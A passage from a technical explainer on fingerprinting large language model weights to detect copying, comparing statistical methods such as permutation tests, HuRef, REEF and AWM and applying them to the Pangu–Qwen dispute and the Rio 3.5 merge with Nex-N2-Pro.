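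The number of pairs tested limits how low a false-match rate an investigator can establish. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) tests a weight comparison on 29 pairs and reports a gap between related and unrelated scores of about 14 times their typical spread, but it lists accidental matches in large model collections as an open problem. Even if all 29 pairs had been unrelated, a method with a 10% false-match rate would have about a one-in-twenty chance of producing no false matches. An investigator searching a catalogue of thousands of models needs a rate far lower than 10%.

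Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, said of the Solar case that cosine similarity alone cannot establish plagiarism, and called for checks based on variance and distributions. The accusation against Huawei had used such a check six months earlier, and it turned out to need a baseline too.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Huawei's paper *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) describes a design that sorts the experts into groups to avoid overloading some processors while others wait. Within days a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub. The paper version, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), argues that Huawei made the model by upcycling Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model from Alibaba.

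Yoon and colleagues calculate the standard deviation of all the numbers in each layer's query matrix, which gives a curve showing how the spread of the weights changes with depth. They do the same for the key, value and output matrices. They rescale each curve to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculate the Pearson correlation between matching curves from the two models. If one model has fewer layers, they stretch its curves to fit. They chose the attention matrices because upcycling can alter the feed-forward part directly and LayerNorm weights are easy to manipulate.

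For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867 for the query curves, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output. News reports repeated the average, 0.927. The feed-forward curves also looked very similar.

Unlike Ko's analysis, this one included controls. Across twelve models, most correlations fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Known descendants had curves close to their parents'. These descendants included two fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B and a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from its own Qwen-1.8B. The mixture-of-experts model is the most relevant control because the group suspected Huawei of upcycling too.

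The controls also show how coarse the method is. It reduces the billions of weights in a 48-layer model to four curves of 48 points, and neighbouring points tend to be similar because neighbouring layers are. Smooth curves often correlate by accident, and correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between mostly unrelated models suggest that this happens here. Yoon and colleagues calculated p-values for their correlations, but the usual formula treats the points as independent, which makes an accidental match look much rarer than it is.

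Within Alibaba's Qwen family, correlations ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, and Yoon and colleagues attribute the variation to models that share methods and infrastructure. If separately trained models can reach 0.9 because one company used the same recipe for both, the 0.927 between the Huawei and Alibaba models is not far above what a shared recipe can produce. The score is more surprising between two companies, but developers do imitate published recipes. The experiment cannot establish how often unrelated pairs score above 0.9, because its twelve models make only 66 pairs, many of them involving the same few models.

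A later paper, *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives further reasons for caution. It found that measures of the weights' overall scale become less reliable under noise and under rescaling that leaves a model's outputs the same. The paper did not test this method, but standard deviation is also a measure of scale. Using its own measure, the paper also found that attention layers separate independently trained models less clearly than feed-forward layers do.

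Yoon and colleagues treat Pangu's reported 13 trillion tokens of training as proof that their fingerprint survives very long training. This reasoning is circular because it assumes that Pangu came from Qwen. *SeedPrints*, which proposes a rival method, reports that existing fingerprints become unreliable when a descendant's further training is on the scale of pretraining.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation, stating that it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend processors and had not continued training another company's model, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. Zhang (2025), in *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, quotes the lab as acknowledging that some basic components included "portions of open-source code from other open-source LLMs", with the original copyright notices. This would explain another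 company's name in the code, but it has no bearing on the weights. Outsiders also cannot test the lab's denial as they could test a series of checkpoints.

The score of 0.927 justified further investigation but was not enough to establish descent. A more direct test would compare the individual entries of the attention matrices. If these came from Qwen and nobody had rearranged them, they should still correlate with Qwen's entries far more strongly than expected by chance, even after a great deal of training.

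### Turning a score into a p-value

Control pairs come from other models, which may differ from the disputed pair in ways that affect the score. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the baseline from the disputed models themselves.

It depends on the feed-forward part of each layer, which contains thousands of hidden units. Each unit calculates one number from the incoming vector. In the common "gated" design, a unit has one row in each of two matrices, called gate and up, and one column in a third, called down. Swapping two units, by moving both rows and the column of each together, does not change the layer's output. The order of the units is therefore arbitrary and comes from the random numbers the model started with.

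Two independent models have no reason to put similar units in the same positions. A fine-tuned model does, because it inherits its parent's order. The test works as follows:

1. Calculate a similarity score for the two models as published.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of one model at random, which changes their order but not what the model does.
3. Calculate the score again, and repeat the shuffle until there are 99 shuffled scores.
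4. Count how many shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by 100.

The result is a p-value, the probability that the real score would rank at least this high if the models were independent. If the real score is higher than all 99 shuffled ones, p = 1/100 = 0.01. If it falls in the middle, p is about 0.5. Zhu and colleagues break exact ties at random. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean there is a 1% chance that the models are independent. In a search through 1,000 unrelated models, about ten would have a p-value of 0.01 or lower by chance.

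A test like this would have caught the mistake in the Solar analysis. Zhu and colleagues also shuffle the positions in the vectors that pass between layers, which reorders the LayerNorm weights. In the earlier example, two unrelated vectors of 4,096 numbers each had an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Shuffling one of them doesn't change its average, so nearly all the shuffled scores would fall between 0.960 and 0.963. The real score of 0.96 would not stand out from these, while a true copy's score of 1.00 would be higher than all of them.

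Shuffled copies cannot provide a baseline for the standard-deviation method, because reordering the numbers in a matrix does not change their standard deviation. Every shuffled copy of Pangu would get the same score as the original, so the method has to rely on control pairs.

Ninety-nine shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.01, and a p-value of one in a million would take 999,999 shuffles. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a faster test. For each layer, they match the hidden units of the two models one-to-one, maximizing the total cosine similarity. They then check how closely the matching follows the original order, in which unit 1 pairs with unit 1 and so on. For independent models the matching is effectively a random shuffle, and a standard formula gives the probability that it would follow the order that closely. Because each layer's units can be shuffled separately, the layers count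 as independent tests, and Fisher's method combines their p-values by adding the logarithms.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models that have public histories and the same architecture as the 7-billion-weight Llama. The models formed 210 pairs, 69 of them related. Some of the results for Llama-2-7B are below. "Below 10⁻³⁰⁷" means that the p-value was too small for the software to represent.

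| Compared with Llama-2-7B | Related? | p-value from 99 shuffles | p-value from pairing units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-7B (first version) | No | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | No | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| CodeLlama-7B | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma-7B | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The method identified all 69 related pairs. Llemma is the hardest case in the table because its lineage includes 750 billion tokens of training after Llama 2, more than a third as much as Llama 2 received. The 99-shuffle scores used the plain distance between the two models' weights. Earlier researchers had rejected that distance as unreliable because some descendants are farther from their parent than unrelated models are. Comparing each distance with the distances computed after shuffling seems to have removed the problem.

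The group also trained two unrelated models that make a much stricter comparison than Phi and GLM. Both had 7 billion weights, the same design and the same data, and they differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the text. After 18 billion tokens, the test that pairs units gave p = 0.82, so similar training had not produced a false match. The run was short compared with Solar's 20 trillion tokens, but this test's guarantee is mathematical and does not depend on the experiment.

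In one real case, the test confirmed a suspicion that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral, descended from Llama-2-70B. The p-value was again too small to represent. For Llama-3.1-70B, an independent model of the same size, the p-value was 0.57.

### What the test assumes

The p-value is exact only if every ordering of the hidden units is equally likely in the random starting weights and the training method does not depend on that ordering. Standard training methods meet the second condition, but setting a different learning rate for each unit according to its position would violate it. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, requires an extended version of the proof, though developers of language models now seldom use it.

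Only one of the two models has to meet these conditions, so a developer can test a suspect model against its own without trusting the publisher's account of how the suspect was trained. If the two models are independent, the p-value is valid whatever the publisher did to the suspect model.

A low p-value is strong evidence of a link, but a high one shows only that the hidden units do not line up as published. If a publisher fine-tunes a copied model and then shuffles its hidden units, the units will no longer match in order and the test will find nothing. The shortcut also needs both models to have the same dimensions.

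The test's definition of independence also differs slightly from Cisco's definition of descent. Zhu and colleagues call two models independent if they began from different random weights, even if one was later trained on the other's answers, whereas Cisco counts formal distillation as a link. Cisco treats two separate training runs as unrelated even if they share a random seed, but the test could flag such runs because they start from identical weights. The test also cannot distinguish a parent and child from two children of the same parent, since both pairs inherit the same order.

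### Shuffled units and different dimensions

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for models whose hidden units someone may have shuffled. They run the same text through both models and record what the gate and up matrices produce for each hidden unit. They then match units between the two models twice, once using the gate values and once using the up values. Anyone who shuffles the units has to move each unit's gate and up rows together, or the model stops working properly. The two pairings should therefore agree if the models are related, whatever order the units are in, but not if they are unrelated.

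This test lacks a proof, so its result is not an exact p-value, but in practice it behaved like one. The results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be, and those for all the related pairs were extremely small. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes another method, MDIR, which also produces p-values and works even when weights have been reordered.

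The second test can compare any layer of one model with any layer of another, so it works on models of different sizes. Meta has disclosed that it made Llama-3.2-3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues compared every pair of layers and worked out which of the larger model's 32 layers had probably supplied the smaller model's 28. In the first layer, the 8,192 retained hidden units appeared to come from all over the original 14,336.

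To simulate a determined copier, the group replaced the feed-forward parts of Vicuna, a descendant of Llama-2-7B, one at a time. Each replacement was twice as wide, started from random weights and learned to reproduce the old part's outputs. The test still found a match in every one of the 32 layers. The test is therefore hard to evade, but it also matched parts that contained no copied weights, so a match in a single layer can come from imitation. An investigator who wants to show that weights were copied should also look for matches in the rest of the model.

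## Fingerprints that survive rearranged weights

A direct comparison can miss a descendant if someone has rearranged its weights. Pruning causes a milder version of this, because removing some units shifts the positions of the rest. Investigators therefore look for properties that rearrangement doesn't change, called invariants, or try to undo the rearrangement before comparing.

### Changes that leave the outputs alone

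In a tiny feed-forward block with two inputs and two hidden units, each unit multiplies the inputs by its input weights and adds the products. It replaces a negative total with zero, then multiplies the result by its output weight.

| | Input weights | Output weight | Result for the input (1, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit A | 3, 1 | 2 | 2 × (3 + 2) = 10 |
| Unit B | −1, 2 | 4 | 4 × (−1 + 4) = 12 |

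The layer's output is 10 + 12 = 22. Listing unit B first gives 12 + 10, and the two orders give the same output for every input. But the list of input weights changes from (3, 1, −1, 2) to (−1, 2, 3, 1), and the cosine similarity of those two lists is −2/15, or about −0.13, so two models that always give identical answers look unrelated by that measure.

A publisher can also rescale a unit. Doubling unit A's input weights to (6, 2) and halving its output weight to 1 still gives 1 × (6 + 4) = 10.

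Multiplying each unit's input weights by its output weight and adding the results gives the same total before and after both changes: 2 × (3, 1) + 4 × (−1, 2) = (2, 10). The order of the units doesn't affect the sum, and the doubling and halving cancel. In a full-sized layer, this calculation is the product of the output matrix and the input matrix.

The attention part has a similar invariant. The score for how well one token's query matches another's key is xᵀQᵀKy. Here x and y are the two tokens' vectors, Q and K are the query and key matrices, and ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. Q and K therefore affect the score only through the product QᵀK. Suppose someone multiplies Q by a matrix A and K by A⁻ᵀ, the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped. The new product is

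(AQ)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀK) = QᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀK = QᵀK

The two A terms cancel, so the scores don't change, although Q and K may look nothing like the originals.

Most current models allow only some choices of A because they use rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. If R is the difference between two tokens' rotations, the score becomes xᵀQᵀRKy, and A cancels only if AᵀR = RAᵀ for every distance between tokens. For a single pair of numbers, only a fixed rotation or a uniform rescaling meets this condition. Even so, *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that such rotations can greatly alter Q and K without affecting the attention scores.

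A publisher can also reorder the numbers in the vectors that pass between layers (the model's internal coordinates) or flip some of their signs, provided every matrix connected to them changes to match. Zeng and colleagues argue that a general rotation, which mixes the coordinates together, would not normally work, because the normalisation weights rescale each coordinate separately. But Zhu and colleagues describe a rotation of Llama-type models that preserves the outputs. One way to do this is to multiply the normalisation weights into the matrices that follow, then set those weights to one. The normalisation then treats all coordinates alike, so the vectors can be rotated, with the connected matrices adjusted to match, without changing the outputs.

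A rotation of this kind does not change a matrix's singular values. They measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors along each of its main directions, and the rotation changes only the directions. Before comparing singular values, an investigator should multiply the normalisation weights into the matrices of both models, because doing so in only one would change that model's singular values.

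### Comparing products of matrices

HuRef, which a group led by Boyi Zeng published in 2024, builds its fingerprint from products like QᵀK. Its first term is EQᵀKEᵀ, where E is the embedding matrix. This matrix product has one number for each pair of tokens, so it doesn't depend on the order of the internal coordinates. HuRef calculates two more terms similarly, one of them from the feed-forward part, and measures the cosine similarity between the two models' terms.

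HuRef works well against simple reordering. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reordered the hidden units, attention weights and internal coordinates of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, first separately and then all together. HuRef's scores stayed stable, while a direct comparison of the weights deteriorated, especially when the internal coordinates were reordered. Zhu and colleagues' rotation breaks HuRef because the normalisation weights are no longer in the positions its formula requires. By the algebra above, multiplying those weights into both models' matrices before the comparison should fix this.

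Long training is a more common difficulty. *SeedPrints* reports HuRef scores, measured against Llama-2-7B, of 0.995 for Vicuna, a light fine-tune, and 0.98 for Meditron, which had 48 billion tokens of further training. CodeLlama, another descendant, had 500 billion and scored only 0.34. In *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026), HuRef gave Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B a score of 0.38, although different companies trained them independently. The other 26 independent pairs in that study scored below 0.1. An unrelated model therefore seems to have scored higher than a true descendant, though the two groups ran HuRef separately and their scores may not be exactly comparable.

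Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, use the product from the two-unit example. For each layer they multiply the output matrix by the input matrix to get a square matrix M, with one row and one column for each of the d internal coordinates. These products look slightly alike even in unrelated models, because training tends to build up a similar pattern along the diagonal. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract the average diagonal value:

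R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The centred residual signature is what remains after the subtraction, and it is specific to one model's weights. The method pairs up the layers of the two models, calculates the cosine similarity of each pair's signatures and averages the results. In small models built like GPT-2, subtracting the diagonal reduced the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

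Thakur and Khoury trained eight of those small models from scratch, each with about 30 million weights, then made descendants by further training, LoRA, pruning up to 70% of the weights and quantizing to as few as 6 bits. On the three models they set aside for testing, all 21 related pairs scored higher than all 24 unrelated ones. Three of the unrelated pairs were a model and a student distilled from it into fresh weights, so the method can distinguish a model that copies another's weights from one that only learned to imitate its answers. Among published models, the method correctly separated three descendants of Llama-2 from seven independent models with the same architecture.

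The method calls a pair related if it scores higher than every independent model in the baseline. With seven independent models, the p-value can't go below 1/8, so a convincing finding needs many more. Models descended from the same base count as one.

### Comparing what models do with the same text

*REEF* (2024) compares the vectors that two models produce inside their layers when they process the same texts. For m texts, the first model's vectors form a matrix X with m rows, and the second's form a matrix Y. REEF turns each into an m × m table, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, which shows how similar the model's vectors are for every pair of texts. It then compares the tables using centred kernel alignment (CKA):

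CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (m − 1)²

The matrix H subtracts the averages, much as Pearson correlation does, and a score of 1 means the tables agree perfectly apart from scale. Rotating the first model's coordinates turns X into XU, where UUᵀ = I, but the table stays the same because XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The two models' vectors can also have different numbers of coordinates, because the size of the table depends only on the number of texts.

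REEF holds up well after long training. *SeedPrints* reports a score of 0.995 for CodeLlama, which HuRef missed. But unrelated models can score almost as high. Zeng and colleagues compared every pair within two groups of ten independent models, one group with about 7 billion weights per model and the other with about 13 billion. REEF scores averaged 0.42 for the smaller models and 0.47 for the larger ones, but many pairs scored above 0.80 and some above 0.95. REEF measures whether models have learned similar distinctions, which they can do without sharing weights. For example, any competent model will treat two recipes as more alike than a recipe and a legal contract.

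In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, both REEF and HuRef identified the correct base model for all 48 derived models, from six base families. The results are compatible because this task was easier. The true parent only had to score higher than the other candidates, so it didn't matter if several unrelated models scored 0.80. A ranking like this only helps if the true parent is among the candidates.

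### Undoing the rearrangement first

AWM, the method of Zeng and colleagues, tries to put the internal coordinates back in order before it compares the attention weights.

1. Find the tokens that both vocabularies contain and take their rows from each embedding matrix. Each column now shows one internal coordinate's values for the same tokens.
2. Pair the columns of the two models one-to-one so that their total cosine similarity, ignoring signs, is as high as possible. This recovers the reordering, and a negative similarity shows that someone has flipped a coordinate's sign.
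3. Apply the same reordering and sign changes to the first model's query and key matrices.
4. Compare each matrix with its counterpart using CKA, which ignores the turns that rotary encoding permits, and average the results over all layers.

When two models have different numbers of layers, AWM scores every layer of one against every layer of the other, then chooses the one-to-one matching with the highest total score. About 100 tokens shared between the vocabularies are enough.

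AWM applies CKA directly to the weights, so it needs no text. It uses an unbiased version of the formula, which leaves out each row's comparison with itself, because the ordinary version inflates the scores of unrelated matrices. For fine-tuned models, the gap between the scores of related and unrelated pairs was 18 times the spread of the unrelated scores with the ordinary version and 356 times with the unbiased one.

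Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 related pairs, ten for each of six kinds of change, and on the 90 unrelated pairs they had used for REEF. The table shows how many true descendants each method found at a 1% false-match rate. The last column gives the results for the method that Yoon and colleagues applied to Huawei's Pangu.

| Change to the base model | AWM | HuRef | REEF | Standard-deviation curves |
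| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning (training on scored answers) | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Adding images, video or sound | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Upcycling | 100% | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Pruning | 100% | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Continued pretraining | 100% | 50% | 20% | 30% |

AWM gives an exact copy a score of 1. Unrelated pairs averaged 0.005 for the smaller models and 0.003 for the larger ones, and none scored above 0.015. Sixteen descendants of Llama-2 scored between 0.97 and 1.00. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had a further 5.5 trillion tokens of training after Qwen2.5, scored about 0.38, calculated from the number of standard deviations above the average unrelated pair that Zeng and colleagues report. That is still far above any unrelated pair, whereas HuRef could not distinguish Qwen2.5-Coder from an unrelated model.

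Other methods do better on lighter changes. *SeedPrints* tested methods on 58 models from LeaFBench, Shao and colleagues' benchmark for fingerprinting methods, and reports each method's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. HuRef and the standard-deviation method both reached 0.99, and REEF reached 0.91. The 58 models covered fine-tuning, quantization, merging and distillation, but not upcycling, pruning or continued pretraining on the scale of Qwen2.5-Coder. A method's overall score therefore depends heavily on which changes the test includes.

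### Traces of the random starting weights

*SeedPrints* relies on preferences for certain tokens that a model has before any training. Given 10,000 random inputs, an untrained Llama-style model chose from about 20% of its tokens for 80% of the inputs, and which tokens it favoured depended on the random starting weights. Training overwrites most of this pattern. The remaining correlation between a trained model and its starting weights was only about 0.006, but it was still above chance.

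The method sends the same random vectors through both models and finds the output positions that receive the lowest average scores in both. For each position, it ranks the inputs by their effect and calculates how well the two models' rankings agree. It then tests whether the agreement is higher than for random numbers and reports a match if the p-value is below 0.01.

*SeedPrints* tested four small models trained on the same text in the same order, starting from different random weights. Each trained model matched its own starting weights, and none of the mismatched pairs tested produced a match. *SeedPrints* also tested one model after further training on computer code, which is very different from the web text it had learned from. Its method recognised the descendant. REEF gave the descendant a score of 0.56 and gave a model of different origin, trained on the same code, 0.58.

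The *SeedPrints* signal is weaker in large models with long histories. Among descendants of Llama-2-7B, its p-value was about 10⁻⁹⁶ for Vicuna, 0.0005 for Meditron and 0.002 for CodeLlama, and the CodeLlama value is close to the cut-off. Zhu and colleagues' test of matching hidden units gave CodeLlama a far smaller p-value, so it is the better choice if nobody has shuffled the units. *SeedPrints* doesn't depend on the order of those units, but these Llama-2 results came from the model's final internal vectors, so reordering the internal coordinates would spoil the results. The version that uses token scores avoids this.

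### Singular values and family resemblance

Chen and colleagues wanted a method that could also recognise models from the same series, such as the 3-billion and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5. For each matrix, they square the singular values, add them up and take the square root. As in the standard-deviation method, this gives a curve across the layers. Their score, called Trace, is the average correlation between the two models' curves.

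The two methods are more alike than they look, because the sum of a matrix's squared singular values equals the sum of its squared entries. If the entries average close to zero, the square root of that sum is roughly their standard deviation multiplied by a constant. In practice, the main difference is that Trace uses seven types of matrix, including the feed-forward ones, while Yoon and colleagues used four.

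The study covers 57 distinct pairs, plus copies with a little random noise added to the weights:

| Relationship | Pairs | Trace scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent developers | 27 | 0.03 to 0.62 |
| Same series, different size | 10 | 0.45 to 0.93 |
| Same base model | 20 | 0.997 to 1.000 |

Models with the same base are clearly separated from the rest, but these were mostly ordinary fine-tunes, which other methods identify equally well. The first two groups overlap, and the AUC for telling them apart is 0.85. Some same-series scores are also fragile. The score for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B fell from 0.62 to 0.03 after the researchers added noise too slight to harm the models. Two sizes that a company trained separately aren't related by descent under Cisco's definition, so a middling Trace score suggests a shared training recipe at most.

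Chen and colleagues also ran the standard-deviation method on their 27 independent pairs. Five of the pairs, or nearly one in five, scored higher than the 0.927 for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, including the pair of Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B at 0.956. The Pangu–Qwen score therefore gives very little support to the claim that Huawei copied Qwen, though it doesn't show that the company trained Pangu from scratch.

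A second measure, subspace alignment, estimates how far a descendant has moved from its base model. It compares the main directions of matching matrices and focuses on those that agree least. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,200 examples reduced the score to 0.976, and fine-tuning it on 52,000 reduced the score to 0.889. But quantizing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits without any training reduced its score to 0.357, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a publisher did much work on the model.

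### How much a perfect test result proves

AWM made no errors on 150 pairs, 90 of them unrelated. Even if those 90 pairs were independent samples, the false-match rate could still be about 3%. The uncertainty is greater because they came from only 20 models and so were not independent. The researchers compared 7-billion-weight models only with each other, and 13-billion-weight models likewise, so the test included no unrelated pairs of clearly different sizes. Such pairs are the natural controls for a suspected case of pruning.

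Chen and colleagues' results for AWM include some pairs of this kind. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B scored 0.020, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B scored 0.084, both above 0.015, the previous highest score for an unrelated pair. The lowest-scoring true descendant in Zeng and colleagues' test was Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta pruned from a larger Llama and then trained further on that model's predictions. Its score works out to about 0.04. If Alibaba trained the two Qwen3 models separately, a pair with no shared ancestry scored about twice as high as a real parent and child, and no single threshold would classify both pairs correctly.

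AWM is still reliable for most cases, since typical descendants score many times higher. For example, it gave Mistral-7B and the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral a score of 0.67. Chen and colleagues list the two as part of the same series, but Zeng and colleagues treat Mixtral models as upcycled from Mistral-7B. Inherited weights explain a score that far above the range for unrelated models much better than a shared recipe does.

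### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on how the suspect model's dimensions compare with those of its possible parent.

- If the depth and width are the same, start with Zhu and colleagues' p-value. If it finds nothing, centred residual signatures can check for shuffled hidden units, and AWM also covers reordered coordinates.
- If the suspect has fewer layers, use AWM with layer matching. Centred residual signatures require equal depth and width.
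- If its vectors are shorter, AWM can still work. Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, pruned from Llama-2-7B, scored about 0.84. Zhu and colleagues' second test, which pairs hidden units by their activity, provides a separate check.
- If the suspect is a mixture of experts and the possible parent is dense, compare the attention weights first, since upcycling often leaves them in place. AWM found all ten upcycled models in its test.
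- If the architectures have no comparable attention matrices, REEF can still compare the models' internal vectors, but its high scores for unrelated models make it suitable only for choosing what to investigate next.

When the two models differ in size, the investigator should also run the chosen method on unrelated models of those two sizes, preferably including some from a single developer. A score of 0.04 would stand out among AWM's published controls, but the Qwen3 result suggests it might not among controls chosen this way.

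## Finding the parents of a merged model and the order of descent

The methods described so far compare a suspect model with one possible parent at a time. A merged model has at least two parents, and its publisher may name only one or none. An investigator who has the weights of the right candidates can use simple arithmetic to recover both the parents and their mixing proportions. Finding out which of two related models came first is harder, because most similarity scores are the same in both directions.

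### Solving for the shares

Suppose Q is a base model, N is a fine-tune of it, and somebody makes a new model R by averaging the two with a share α for N:

R = αN + (1 − α)Q

Subtracting Q from both sides gives

R − Q = α(N − Q)

In this invented example, one weight is 1.00 in Q, 1.10 in N and 1.06 in R, so α = 0.06/0.10 = 0.6. The evidence comes from getting the same α across many weights, since any single weight gives some value of α. S is another fine-tune of Q, made independently of N.

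| | Q | N | R | S | Share of N in R | Share of N in S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Weight 2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.47 | −0.53 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Weight 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

With millions of weights, the investigator fits one share to all of them by regression, which finds the value of α that leaves the smallest total squared error:

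α = Σ (rᵢ − qᵢ)(nᵢ − qᵢ) / Σ (nᵢ − qᵢ)²

The cosine similarity between the two lists of differences measures how well the mixture fits. It is 1 for R and about −0.2 for S. Squaring the cosine gives the proportion of R's squared difference from Q that the mixture explains.

Subtracting Q removes what R, S and N all inherited and leaves only what each developer changed, so it serves the same purpose as removing library code from a malware sample. Without the subtraction, the three models would look almost identical. If fine-tuning changes a model's weights by 2% of their size, the cosine similarity is 0.9998 between the fine-tune and its base, and 0.9996 between two unrelated fine-tunes of that base.

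### Rio 3.5 Open 397B

In June 2026 IplanRio, the city of Rio de Janeiro's computing company, published a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are used for each token. According to the official description, reported in Exame's *Prefeitura do Rio lança IA própria e supera modelos abertos* (2026), IplanRio made the model by further training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. The team's own test results showed the new model beating Qwen on several tasks.

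On 14 June the Chinese laboratory Nex-AGI objected. In *Rio-3.5-Open-397B ≈ 0.6 x Nex-N2_pro + 0.4 x Qwen*, posted on the laboratory's GitHub page, 00INDEX claimed that the Rio weights were a direct merge of Qwen with Nex-AGI's own model. That model also descends from Qwen, since Nex-AGI's *Nex-N2-Pro* model card lists Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as its base. If the claim is right, Rio's weights are Qwen's plus about 60% of the changes Nex-AGI made.

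AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026) gives the results that Nex-AGI posted for different parts of the network:

| Part of the model | Share of Nex | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts chosen by the router | 0.571 | 0.993 |
| Output matrix, which scores the possible next tokens | 0.574 | 0.991 |
| Attention | about 0.585 | 0.986 |
| Linear attention, a cheaper variant | about 0.586 | 0.984 |

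According to the copy of Nex-AGI's post in *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge*, the blend was the same in all 60 layers, and the match was thousands of standard deviations above chance. That figure is plausible because chance alone typically gives a cosine of only about 0.0002 in a large matrix, and 0.993 is thousands of times that. But real fine-tunes of one base may change in slightly similar ways, so a comparison with other fine-tunes is more informative than this calculation. Nex-AGI reported that other fine-tunes did not fit as mixtures.

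The ratio of 0.6 to 0.4 is rounded. The measured share for the experts was 0.571, give or take 0.0016, and the shares for other parts were slightly higher. A single recipe applied to the whole model should give every part the same share, so either the recipe varied or something else changed the weights slightly. The difference is too small to cast doubt on the merge.

A cosine of 0.993 leaves 1.4% of the squared difference unexplained, and 0.984 leaves 3.2%. Rounding may account for much of this. Exame puts the files at about 807 GB, or two bytes per weight, and the usual two-byte format keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 1 and 2 it can store only multiples of 1/128. In the first example, N would become 141/128 and R 136/128, which gives a share of 8/13, or 0.615. Such errors mostly cancel when the regression averages over millions of weights, but they still lower the cosine.

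A small amount of training after the merge would also lower the cosine, so these figures support the merge more firmly than they support Nex-AGI's stronger claim that it found no sign of any training by IplanRio. A stricter test would rebuild the merge from the two published parents and compare the result with Rio's files weight by weight. If every difference were within rounding error, that would rule out further training.

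Nex-AGI's other evidence came from the model's answers. Rio's service sent the model a hidden instruction that it was Rio. Without that instruction, Nex-AGI asked the model 120 questions about its identity. In 95 replies (79%) the name given was Nex, and in none was it Rio. The replies also reproduced Nex-AGI's description of its own organisation. Training on another model's answers can also cause a model to give the wrong name, so the replies are weaker evidence of copied weights than the regression.

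Nex-AGI had an interest in the outcome, and AkitaOnRails considered its evidence strong but did not repeat the analysis. IplanRio soon admitted the merge, though. The revised model card, prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, names both parents and includes an apology. It also describes a second stage, on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a stronger model's assessment of them. According to the card, the merged model was uploaded by mistake instead of the final distilled one. Gonçalves (2026), in *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA*, reports that IplanRio gave the same explanation to the Brazilian technology site TecMundo. The parents are therefore not in dispute, but the exact proportions still rest on Nex-AGI's figures.

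The wrong upload would explain why the files showed no clear sign of IplanRio's own training. It doesn't explain why IplanRio credited Qwen and left out Nex in the first model card, because by IplanRio's account the final model also started from the merge. Nex-AGI also overstated its case by writing that IplanRio had presented the model as original, when the card listed Qwen as the base.

IplanRio removed the weight files, and on 20 June it was still promising on the model card to release the correct version as soon as possible. Outsiders would need that version to check the account of the second stage. If the account is right, a regression on the final model should still find a large share of Nex, with a bigger unexplained remainder from the distillation. The merged weights were still online elsewhere in July, in a compressed copy by the user tarruda, *Rio-3.5-Open-397B-GGUF*, which credited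 both Nex-AGI and Qwen.

### Merges that are harder to undo

Rio was an easy case because it had two parents, both public, mixed in nearly the same proportions throughout. If a merge may contain several fine-tunes of one base, the investigator regresses R − Q on all the candidates' differences from the base at once and gets a share for each. This works well if the candidates changed the base in unrelated ways. If two of them are successive versions of the same fine-tune, their differences are nearly identical, and the regression can't reliably separate their shares.

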